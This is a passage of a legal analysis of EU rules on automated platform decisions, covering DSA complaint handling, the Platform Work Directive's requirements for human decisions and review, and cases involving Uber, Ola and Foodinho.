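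The number of reversals may be more informative than the rate. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in six months. That is roughly three times the 2.3 million mistaken automated removals that its reported precision implies for the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and complaints can also concern accounts, comments and rejected notices. But many users with good grounds to complain never do, so a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to explain the difference.

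YouTube's low rate is also ambiguous. Its first decisions may be better, its users may file weaker complaints, or its reviewers may defer to the original decision. Article 23 allows a platform, after a warning, to suspend the processing of complaints from people who often file "manifestly unfounded complaints". YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions that very large platforms reported. This is consistent with YouTube receiving many unfounded complaints, but YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

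### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Husovec explains that they can do this without complaining to the platform first, and the Act sets no time limit. The body's decisions do not bind the platform. Husovec describes the arrangement as a system of second opinions that platforms cannot easily ignore and have to pay for if they lose.

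Dispute bodies found against very large platforms in 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 cases they decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. The largest social networks had similar results before Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin. In its first ten months, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, found about 3,300 of them eligible and made more than 1,500 decisions, overturning the platform's decision in over three-quarters of those (*Transparency Report*, 2025). Glismann (2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that by May 2026 it had found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

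These rates overstate how often the platforms' own reviewers are wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, and some platforms lose because they never supply the disputed content, as Jahangir notes on the website Tech Policy Press. Not supplying it is a failure by the platform, but it doesn't show that the post complied with the rules.

Appeals Centre Europe guarantees that a person will review every case, which is more than paragraph 6 clearly requires of the platforms. It can do this because it handles thousands of disputes, not millions. Users of very large platforms submitted only 14,989 disputes to all the out-of-court bodies combined in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints the platforms decided.

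Husovec, who helped develop the idea behind Article 21, expects the fees to encourage platforms to make fewer mistakes. At the current volume, the incentive is tiny. If a lost case cost a platform €100, the 6,641 cases that very large platforms lost in those six months would have cost them a total of about €664,000. TikTok alone would have to pay far more than that to employ the 642 reviewers needed to give each complaint two minutes.

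## Platform work: decisions reserved to people and regular evaluation of systems

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to block someone's account. This involves a person earlier than the Digital Services Act does, under which a platform can remove a video first and involve a person only if the user complains. A courier who loses access to an app loses income immediately. Article 10 also requires the platform to evaluate regularly how its automated systems affect the people who work through it.

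### Which platforms, people and systems

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to digital labour platforms. These are companies that provide a service at a customer's request and at least partly online, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. Ride-hailing and food delivery apps are the best-known examples. Microwork sites, where large numbers of people do small online tasks such as tagging, can also qualify. The Directive does not cover websites that only list local plumbers, or holiday rental sites, whose main purpose is to share assets. It applies wherever the company is based, as long as people do the work in the EU.

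Much of the Directive concerns whether people who work through platforms are employees. Most of its rules on automated systems apply whether or not they are, because these rules protect every "person performing platform work", including the genuinely self-employed. Couriers who have a contract with a subcontractor must receive the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly.

The Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people's work, such as those about assignments, pay, working time or accounts. This scope is wider than that of Article 22 GDPR, which stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved. If a manager studies a fraud score carefully and then decides for herself, the score has still supported her decision, so the Directive still covers the system.

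### Decisions that only a person may take

Article 10(5) requires that a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". The rule has no exception for contracts, consent or authorisation by law. Member states can give workers more protection, but they cannot pass a law that allows automatic blocking. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, by contrast, lets them authorise automated police decisions by law.

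The rule covers temporary measures. Recital 46 of the Directive defines restricting an account as any limitation on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Article 10(5) sets no minimum length for a restriction, so a platform has a much weaker argument here than under the GDPR, where it might argue that a two-hour block is too short to affect a driver significantly.

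The limits of Article 10(5) are less clear for pay and recruitment. Article 11, on explanations and review, lists refusing payment for work and blocking an account as separate decisions, while Article 10(5) does not mention pay. Software can therefore probably refuse €6 for a delivery that a customer says never arrived, although withholding a month's earnings might be of equivalent detriment. Applicants seem to fall outside the rule, since they have no account or contract to lose. Article 7, which bans certain uses of personal data, expressly applies from the start of recruitment, but Article 10 has no such clause. An applicant rejected by software would have to rely on Article 22 GDPR.

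Software may still lift a block by itself, because only decisions against the worker need a person.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

Uber told four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers sued in Amsterdam under the GDPR, with support from the data trust Worker Info Exchange.

Uber said that software applying dozens of rules detected possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then examined other facts to confirm it or rule it out. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court relied on Uber's account, under which two employees had to agree before a driver lost access.

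The Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples of, or figures on, cases where a conversation with the risk team in Kraków had decided whether a driver stayed blocked.

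The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Uber claimed to follow the same procedure for all four drivers, so the court must have given more weight to what happened in each case than to the internal protocol. Its evidence of human judgment was still indirect, because an employee can interview a driver and then do what the software recommends, or overrule the software after studying the file for an hour without calling the driver. But an interview at least gives the employee information that the software did not have.

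The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, six British drivers sought information from Uber about their data and its automated decisions. In the other, Ola drivers asked about, among other things, their fraud probability scores, their "earning profiles" and how Ola allocated rides (WageIndicator). The companies objected that the answers would reveal trade secrets. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, explains that the court thought withholding everything would be disproportionate. The companies had to disclose in general terms the factors behind automated decisions and their relative weight.

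In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

Metikoš called the judgments a partial victory. The court had limited the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions to those that are *solely* automated, so drivers have no such right when a person takes the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm. The Directive largely removes this problem for platform work because it covers systems that "take or support" decisions.

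### The 2026 fine

Uber's deactivations also led to one of the largest fines imposed under the GDPR. In 2020 a French human rights organisation complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

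According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the decisions at issue were made by Uber's systems, which temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, but it has appealed.

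Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

If Uber is right, most of the case concerns temporary blocks, where Article 10(5) would make the largest difference. Under the GDPR, a company can argue that a short block is not significant, or that automation is necessary for its contract with the driver. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) suggests that the analysis would have been different under the Digital Omnibus, which would make the contract argument easier. Neither argument is available under Article 10(5), where the only question is whether a person took the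 decision.

The Directive applies the GDPR's upper limit for fines to breaches of Article 10. For Uber, that limit is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion on its 2025 figures. The Dutch fine was a little under half of that.

### When software recommends and a person confirms

Suppose customers report that five of a courier's deliveries never arrived. Software compares the reports with his location data and recommends closing his account. If an employee clicks "confirm" twenty seconds after seeing the recommendation, has she taken the decision?

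A recommendation is not unlawful in itself, because the Directive expects systems to *support* decisions. But to comply with Article 10(5), the platform would need to show more than that she was free to refuse. Under the GDPR, a decision is still solely automated if human involvement is only symbolic. Recital 48 presents the human decision as a requirement "in addition to" the GDPR, so Article 10(5) can hardly be satisfied by less involvement than the GDPR already demands.

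The minimum is therefore probably the data protection authorities' standard for meaningful involvement. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority wrote in a 2025 draft on that standard that assessors must also use their power to overrule the algorithm when warranted. In the courier's case, this suggests that the employee should at least check the location data and the customers' messages for an innocent explanation, such as a wrong address or a shared entrance.

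The words "taken by" in Article 10(5) may in some cases require more than meaningful involvement, the standard under Article 22 GDPR. For example, software might be set to close an account in ten minutes unless an employee objects. The employee studies the file and has doubts, but gets distracted and does nothing, so the software closes the account. Her involvement was arguably meaningful, since she had the facts and the power to change the result, but nobody took the decision to close the account. A system of vetoes might therefore comply with Article 22 GDPR and still breach Article 10(5).

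A general rule set by a manager is not enough either. If she instructs the software to deactivate every driver whose rating falls below 4.2, a human has chosen the threshold, but Article 10(5) concerns the decision to block the account of "a person". The software still makes that decision for each driver, and nobody checks whether the low ratings came from, for example, one group of drunk passengers.

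After SCHUFA, a court could treat a recommendation that employees nearly always follow as the decision itself. Under the GDPR, the company could still look for an exception. Under Article 10(5) it would simply be in breach, which may be harsh on a platform with an accurate system and careful staff. A court should therefore look beyond the rate of agreement, for example at how long employees spend on a case, which records they open and whether they ever contact the worker. Article 21 of the Directive lets national courts order a platform to disclose this evidence, including confidential material. The drivers in Amsterdam, by contrast, had to rely largely on gaps in Uber's explanation to win.

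### Fraud, speed and cost

Platforms have practical reasons to prefer automatic blocking. Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of inflating fares with unnecessary detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A driver can do either many times in an evening. Speed matters even more if someone has stolen a driver's phone and is picking up passengers in his name, but Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies.

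The rule does not require a full investigation before every suspension. An employee on night duty could look at the evidence that an account was stolen, suspend it as a precaution within a minute or two, and leave further investigation to a colleague in the morning. A precautionary suspension can reasonably rest on less evidence than a termination. The platform would have to accept a short delay and staff a night shift, which can reasonably be expected of a company whose drivers work at night.

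Uber also argued in Amsterdam that information about its fraud detection would help people evade it. That is a reason to limit what the platform explains to drivers, but it does not justify letting software take the decision, because having an employee read the file reveals nothing about the detection rules to a fraudster.

The cost of human review depends on the number of cases. Uber called the Dutch fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Spending an hour on each case would have taken one employee less than a month. Temporary suspensions are probably far more common. If a platform has 20,000 couriers and its software recommends blocking 5 per cent of them every month, reviewing the 1,000 cases for twenty minutes each would take about 333 hours, or two and a half full-time employees. A company of this size can afford that.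 Many false alarms would raise the cost, giving the platform a reason to improve the software but also to hurry its staff.

The platforms' case is stronger for routine blocks. When a driver's licence or insurance expires, software can stop sending him passengers without judging his conduct, and a human will nearly always agree. Under the wide definition in recital 46, this still restricts the account, so a person has to take the decision. Human review can help even here, since the driver may have uploaded a new licence that the software could not read. But employees will make most of these decisions with a click, and those who do this all day may treat fraud cases the same way. The Directive has no exception for blocks that depend on a plain legal requirement and end as soon as the driver meets it, though one would have been sensible.

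### Foodinho and the ranking of riders

A platform can also make someone's work much less profitable without blocking their account. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined both practices at Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo.

In its first decision, in June 2021, the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The company used an "excellence system" to score riders, and those with higher scores could book working hours before the others. The score depended partly on feedback from customers and restaurants and on whether the rider worked at busy times. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly informed riders about the system or ensured that its results were accurate. Riders also had no adequate way to obtain human intervention, give their view or contest a decision, even when the system excluded them from work. The Garante ordered the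 company to fix these faults and to prevent discriminatory use of the feedback.

The second investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, the platform sent a standard message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that the company lacked the safeguards Article 22 GDPR requires for automated decisions, both in scoring and allocating work and in blocking accounts. It also objected to the company collecting riders' locations when they were not working and banned it from using facial recognition to verify their identity.

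The message to the dead rider shows what can go wrong when nobody looks at a case before the account is closed. Article 10(5) would now clearly require a person to decide whether to close it. It is less certain whether the article would cover the excellence score. A rider who can book only the hours that others have left has less access to assignments, which recital 46 counts as a restriction. But when there are more riders than hours, some riders will always have to choose last. If every low ranking were a restriction, a human would have to allocate nearly every shift, and the Directive is plainly written on the assumption that software will do some of this work, since its definition includes systems that *take* decisions on access to assignments.

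The better distinction is probably between allocating work and excluding someone from it. Software may send an order to the nearest courier, or offer Saturday's hours to riders in order of their scores. If it bars a rider from booking for a week because his score has fallen below a threshold, it has restricted his account. The difficult case is a rider whose score is so low that he can book almost nothing for months. Nobody has formally restricted his account, but he would have a good argument that the effect is of equivalent detriment.

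Disputes over ordinary work allocation and pay will continue under the GDPR. The Dutch foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim against Uber, arguing that it breaches Article 22 both by setting drivers' pay automatically and by allocating rides automatically. If the claim fails, platforms will have an incentive to stop blocking workers' accounts, which now requires a human decision, and instead give those workers low rankings and lower pay, which might not require one.

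### Evaluating the systems every two years

The rest of Article 10 can address such problems. Under paragraph 1, platforms must oversee their automated systems and regularly evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment. The duty also covers decisions that software only supported, such as account closures in which an employee made the final choice.

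An evaluation can reveal unfairness that is hard to see in any single case. Suppose a delivery platform lowers a rider's score whenever he misses a Friday evening shift. Each reduction follows the rules, and an employee who checks one rider's score will find nothing wrong. The platform then compares 200 riders who never work on Friday evenings with 2,000 who do, and finds that the first group gets 40 per cent fewer hours during the rest of the week. Some of the 200 are observant Jews and others have children to look after. The platform may have a good reason to reward Friday work, but it now has to consider whether a penalty this large is discriminatory.

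Under paragraph 3, if oversight or an evaluation identifies a high risk of discrimination, or finds that individual decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", changing the system or ceasing to use it. The duty also applies to problems found through day-to-day oversight between evaluations, which matters in a business where many people may leave within two years. It covers only future decisions, so a rider who has already lost hours must rely on the separate rules on review and correction in Article 11.

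The platform carries out the evaluation itself. The Directive requires no outside auditor, sets no method and does not define a "high" risk of discrimination. The main check comes from other people's part in the process and access to its results:

| | Part in the evaluation | Information about the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives of employed platform workers | The platform must involve them | The platform must send it to them |
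| Representatives of self-employed people, where national law provides for them | No right to take part | The platform must send it to them, as far as data protection is concerned |
| Individual workers, whatever their status | None | On request |
| National authorities | None | On request |

A courier has the same right to a human decision about his account whether he is employed or self-employed. But if a platform treats all its couriers as self-employed, it may have no workers' representatives to involve and can evaluate its systems alone. The couriers can challenge that classification under another part of the Directive, which presumes an employment relationship where the facts, including the platform's use of automated systems, indicate that it directs and controls their work.

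Representatives who do take part may struggle to question the analysis. Article 13 allows them an expert of their choice, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. That right applies when the platform consults them about introducing a system or changing it substantially, and Article 10 does not expressly extend it to the evaluation. The Directive also requires only "involvement", which could range from helping to choose the comparisons to attending one meeting about a finished report. Representatives who see the data early could ask for the Friday comparison, but those who receive only the platform's conclusions may never learn that it wasn't made.

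As with air passenger data, limits on the use of sensitive information make some discrimination hard to measure. Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems to infer ethnic origin, religion, disability or health. An evaluator can compare riders by age or sex if the platform lawfully holds that information, but cannot have the system guess who is Muslim from names or prayer breaks. A voluntary, anonymous survey could provide some of the missing information. Riders may be reluctant to answer a survey run by the company that allocates their work, so their representatives would be better placed to conduct it.

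## Platform work: explanation, review and correction of decisions

An evaluation every two years does little to help a courier who is suspended today. Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, the Platform Work Directive, gives him the right to reasons, an explanation and a review, and to a correction if the platform has infringed his rights. A person must make the decision to suspend him, so Article 11 deals mainly with cases where that person made a mistake or the software gave her a wrong recommendation.

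Such cases may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, but they suggest that workers would often have reason to use a right to correction.

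### From suspension to correction

Suppose a delivery platform suspends a courier on Wednesday 13 January 2027, with immediate effect. According to its software, he had marked several orders as delivered while hundreds of metres from the customers' doors, and an employee approved the suspension. In fact, tall buildings had distorted his phone's location signal. Assume that national law follows the Directive word for word.

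A platform that suspends a worker's account over a location mismatch must give the worker a written statement of reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, even if the worker doesn't ask for one. The same duty applies when a platform refuses to pay for work or changes someone's contractual status. Article 9 also requires platforms to tell people in advance the grounds for suspending accounts. The worker can compare the statement with those grounds, and has another objection if location mismatches aren't among them.

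The worker can also ask for an oral or written explanation, which the platform must give "without undue delay". This right covers any decision within the Directive's scope that software took or supported, including less serious ones, such as who gets an order. It extends to "the lack of a decision" under recital 49. The European Trade Union Confederation's guide *Interpreting the Platform Work Directive* (2026) gives the example of a worker whom the app quietly stops offering work. That worker has no suspension to challenge but could still ask why the orders stopped.

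The platform must name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind the decision. This person must have the competence, training and authority to discuss and clarify it. Article 10 requires the people who oversee the systems to have the power to override automated decisions, but Article 11 does not give the contact person that power. The contact person may therefore agree that the location data look odd but be unable to lift the suspension.

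He needs a review for that, and he or a representative can request one. The platform must send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. A message saying only that the platform has looked again and found a breach of its terms would not meet this standard. The reply would have to address what he wrote about the buildings. He stays suspended in the meantime, since nothing in Article 11 restores access during a review.

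If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and in any event within two weeks of adopting it. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. A mistake alone does not trigger this duty. The courier has a good argument that the platform infringed his rights, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the platform relied on a false location. A courier suspended for two deliveries that really were late can demand a review, but may not be able to name a right that the platform infringed unless his contract or national labour law protects him.

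The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or ceasing to use it. ETUC's summary links this duty to cases where it is too late to correct the decision, but under the Directive the duty applies "in any event". Even if the platform reinstates the courier the next morning, it must still address the location errors near tall buildings that would otherwise lead it to suspend other couriers.

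### When the courier asks on day 13

The two-week periods for the reply and the correction start at different moments. The reply period runs from the request and the correction period from the adoption of the decision. Suppose the courier spends the first days trying to reach the contact person and requests a review only on day 13:

| Date | Day | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 January | 0 | Suspension takes effect; written reasons due |
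| Tuesday 26 January | 13 | Courier requests a review |
| Wednesday 27 January | 14 | Correction due, if the suspension infringed his rights |
| Tuesday 9 February | 27 | Reply to the request due |

The platform has one day left to correct the suspension and two weeks to answer the worker's letter explaining why it should. If he writes *n* days after the suspension, the reply is due *n* days after the deadline for correction. The two deadlines coincide only if he writes on the day of the suspension. If he waits three weeks, the deadline for correction has passed before he writes.

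The period for correction seems to run from the original suspension, although starting it from the platform's decision on the review would avoid this problem. The sentence begins with "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", which is the original suspension, so "the adoption of the decision" can hardly refer to the decision on the review. ETUC also counts from the original decision. Recital 49 gives some support to the view that the wording is a drafting slip, since it requires correction "without undue delay" and mentions no two-week limit.

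The literal reading makes sense if the duty to correct does not depend on a complaint. On that view, a platform that has wrongly suspended someone has two weeks from the suspension to find and correct its mistake. If he complains on day 13 and the platform takes until 9 February to reinstate him, it has replied on time but corrected the decision 13 days late. This is strict, but the platform chose to suspend him and had the location data from the start.

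The duty to correct should continue after the deadline. Otherwise a platform could wait two weeks and then declare correction impossible. Reinstatement does not return the earnings he has lost. If he normally makes €350 a week, 27 days without access cost him about €1,350. The compensation clause in Article 11 arguably covers that sum, because he can no longer work those days. Article 18 separately requires member states to provide a right to redress, including adequate compensation, even for people whose contracts have ended.

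National legislators could remove the oddity by requiring the platform to lift the suspension if it has not replied by the correction deadline, since the Directive allows rules that are more favourable to workers. Member states may not lengthen the correction period, so they could not start it only when the platform replies.

### Whether a person must carry out the review

Article 11 is headed "Human review", but it never calls the reviewer a "human" or a "person". The courier may ask "the digital labour platform" to review the decision, and "the digital labour platform" must respond. The contact person is the only individual on the platform's side that the article mentions.

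A platform could argue from this that software may carry out the review. The legislators wrote "by a human being" in Article 10(5), where they wanted a person to take the original decision. They also did not copy the rule in the earlier Digital Services Act that expressly forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means.

The argument that a human must carry out the review is stronger. The heading is part of the enacted text, and it would describe nothing in the article if software could do the reviewing, since the contact person explains decisions and does not review them. Recitals 49 and 54 also refer to "human review" of decisions. On the day of the transposition deadline, the Commission listed "access to human review of significant decisions" among the Directive's requirements, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*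 (The Brussels Times, 2026). ETUC also interprets the provision as requiring human review.

The suspended courier has a further argument, because refusing to lift the suspension keeps him from working and so looks like a decision to restrict his account, which only a person may take. This argument does not help someone who disputes an unpaid €6 delivery, because software could probably take the original decision. The heading and the recitals matter most in such disputes, since the review may be the only time a person looks at the case.

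Even on the stricter reading, the Directive does not stop the employee who suspended the courier from reviewing her own decision, and she may be reluctant to find that she got it wrong. Article 11 sets standards for the contact person's training and authority, but not for the reviewer's. A platform that wanted useful reviews would give the case to a colleague who had not seen it before and could reinstate the courier without asking permission.

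### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice has considered what makes an explanation of an automated decision adequate, though under the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

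The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to obtain the result. A detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, nor would a complex formula, which she could not understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be adequate. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests. National law could not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

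From an explanation of this kind, the courier might learn that the software flags anyone who confirms five deliveries in a week from more than 300 metres away, that it counted six in his case, and that four would not have triggered a flag. He could then look up the six addresses and find that they were all among the same towers.

But the courier may have no claim under that judgment, because a person suspended him and the GDPR right may be limited to solely automated decisions, as in the Amsterdam cases. If so, he would have to rely on Article 11 of the Directive.

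The Court's standard should still guide the reading of Article 11, because the Directive requires a "transparent and intelligible" explanation in "clear and plain language", which closely follows the GDPR wording that the Court relied on. Article 11 also covers more than the logic of an automated process, which was the subject of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The courier can ask for the facts and reasons behind the whole decision, including what the employee checked and why she agreed with the software. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, but only for some high-risk systems.

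Trade secrets will remain a point of dispute. ETUC complains that companies use the GDPR's protection of trade secrets to resist requests for data, and it expects the same provisions to apply to platform work. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a platform cannot simply refuse, but the courier may wait many months for an authority or a court to weigh the competing interests, and the Directive's two-week periods do not bind those bodies.

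### The exclusion of business users

Article 11 does not apply to people who are also "business users" under Regulation 2019/1150, the EU law on fairness between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. This excludes only those self-employed people who meet the Regulation's definition, and Recital 54 extends the review of significant decisions to people without an employment relationship. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the rights to written reasons and a contact person as unavailable to independent contractors, which is too broad.

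A business user offers goods or services to *consumers* through an online intermediation service, meaning one that helps the two sides start direct transactions with each other. A freelance translator who finds only corporate clients through a platform is therefore not a business user. A food courier probably isn't one either, at least where the customer orders from the restaurant and pays the platform for delivery, because the courier doesn't offer the customer anything directly.

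Drivers are harder to classify. An intermediation service under the Regulation must be an "information society service", broadly a paid service provided online at a distance. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that Uber's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service, not an information society service. In 2020 it held that a Romanian app connecting passengers with licensed taxi drivers was an information society service. A self-employed taxi driver on an app like the Romanian one may well lose the protection of Article 11, while a driver on a service like the one in the Uber case would keep it.

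Recital 54 justifies the exclusion by giving priority to the Regulation's own provisions on "human review", but the Regulation's articles on suspensions and complaints do not mention a human reviewer. They require the platform to give reasons when it suspends someone and, normally, 30 days' notice before it ends the whole service. Platforms must also run a free complaint system, unless they are small companies, and deal with complaints within a reasonable time, but there is no two-week limit. An excluded taxi driver is therefore worse off than a courier at the review stage, but he keeps the right to have a person take the original decision, because the exclusion applies only to Article 11.

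The Regulation was still in force in early December 2026, but the Commission proposed repealing it in the Digital Omnibus, arguing that newer laws such as the Digital Services Act cover much of the same area. Certain provisions that other laws refer to would remain for some years. If the whole Regulation is eventually repealed and nobody amends the Directive, it will be unclear whether the exclusion lapses too or continues to refer to the repealed definition. Deleting the exclusion would be better, since the people it covers would otherwise have neither set of rights.

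### Enforcement

The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the Directive, "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". ETUC expects labour inspectorates or similar bodies to deal with the rest. A suspension based on a false location is plainly a data protection matter, but if the platform answers a request for review a month late, either authority could think the case belongs to the other. Article 24 requires them to cooperate and exchange information.

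The GDPR's upper limit for fines applies to breaches of all these articles, and this rule is not limited to data protection matters. For a platform with a worldwide annual turnover below €500 million, the limit is €20 million.

Data protection authorities also work slowly in cross-border cases. French drivers' complaints about Uber went to the Dutch authority, which fined the company six years later. The Directive relies on the same GDPR rules for cooperation between authorities, so the authority in the country where the platform has its European headquarters may again have to lead. That would be awkward while only some countries have implemented the Directive.

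Courts may be a faster route for one courier who wants his account back. Under Article 19, representatives and organisations with a legitimate interest in defending platform workers must be able to bring administrative or court proceedings on behalf of one or several of them. This matters, according to ETUC, because unions in many countries can represent workers only in labour courts, whereas disputes about data usually go to civil courts. A joint claim would let the couriers suspended near the tall buildings share the cost and show that the errors have a common cause.

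A courier may also fear losing future work if he complains. Article 23 forbids a platform to terminate his contract because he used his rights. If he shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must generally prove that it had another reason. Without that rule, he would have to prove the platform's motive, which it could conceal by citing a fall in his score.

### National laws in December 2026

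Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to EUobserver's count (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*; details in Haász 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They report that France was still drafting its law and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft.

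Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on the day of the deadline (NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026)). The government's July draft, in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), opens with a clause that has no counterpart in the Directive. It requires courts and authorities to interpret the decree consistently with the AI Act and Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence, "in every case" ensuring human oversight of, and intervention in, automated monitoring and decision-making systems. A clause like this would help a courier argue that a person must conduct the review.

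However, "intervention" is weaker than the Directive's "taken by a human being", so the clause could not replace a specific rule on suspensions. Weisz (2026), in *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali, decreto e subordinazione*, describes the draft as banning dismissal by an algorithm. A rule limited to dismissals would be too narrow, since the Directive also requires a person to decide on temporary suspensions. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) says the algorithm can no longer decide riders' fate at work. This is an overstatement, because software may still rank riders and assign orders.

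Before its new Platform Work Act, Estonia had no separate employment law rules on automated monitoring or decisions, and couriers had to rely on general contract law, safety law and the GDPR. Italy, by contrast, already required employers to inform workers about such systems, and under the July draft a platform could meet the old and new duties with a single document. Italian courts can therefore interpret the new rights alongside older ones, while Estonian courts have little to rely on except the new act and the Directive it implements.

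In the autumn, a committee at Greece's labour ministry was working on the transposition, and on 5 October fourteen delivery workers' unions sent it a memorandum calling for stronger protection (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*). The law is still in preparation, so Greece could use it to settle who conducts the review and what happens to a late request. If Greece only copies Article 11, couriers will have to wait for a court to answer both questions.

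*A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's transposition, lists the lack of effective appeal mechanisms among the main problems of platform work. Until Germany legislates, a suspended courier there can rely on the GDPR, his contract and existing labour law, and he might also sue the state. Under long-standing case law of the Court of Justice, a person can claim damages from a member state that failed to transpose a directive in time, if the directive was meant to give him sufficiently definite rights and the failure caused his loss. The right to a written reply within two weeks is definite enough, but the courier would have to prove that he would have got his account back sooner with a reply.

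The Commission can also take countries to court for transposing a directive late. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on the whistle-blower directive, as Simet and Bacciarelli recall. Such a fine goes to the EU budget, not to the courier.

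## Who the human overseer must be, and whether oversight works

Under Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive, national law must require platforms to have enough people to oversee and evaluate their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job, including when they say the software is wrong.

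The other provisions contain much less about the person. A dash in the table means that the provision has no such requirement.

| Provision and person | Competence | Training | Power to override | Enough staff | Protection from reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR: person who intervenes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Article 11 Law Enforcement Directive: person who intervenes | – | – | – | – | – |
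| Article 20(6) Digital Services Act: staff who supervise complaint decisions | "Appropriately qualified" | – | – | – | – |
| Article 10(2) Platform Work Directive: overseers and evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 10(5) Platform Work Directive: person who blocks an account | – | – | – | – | – |
| Article 11(1) Platform Work Directive: contact person | Yes | Yes | Only authority to discuss and clarify | – | – |

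The first two rows don't mean that anyone can be the overseer. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for reviewers. But the data protection authorities' standard for meaningful involvement, which they also apply to the police, requires reviewers to have authority and competence. That standard comes from guidelines, so a police officer who loses a promotion for questioning a risk score can't rely on it.

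The Digital Services Act does not define "appropriately qualified". For the complaint about the Maltese video, a supervisor would need to know the platform's rules on violence and either understand Maltese or have help from someone who does. Very large platforms must disclose their moderators' qualifications and languages, but the Act sets no minimum for either.

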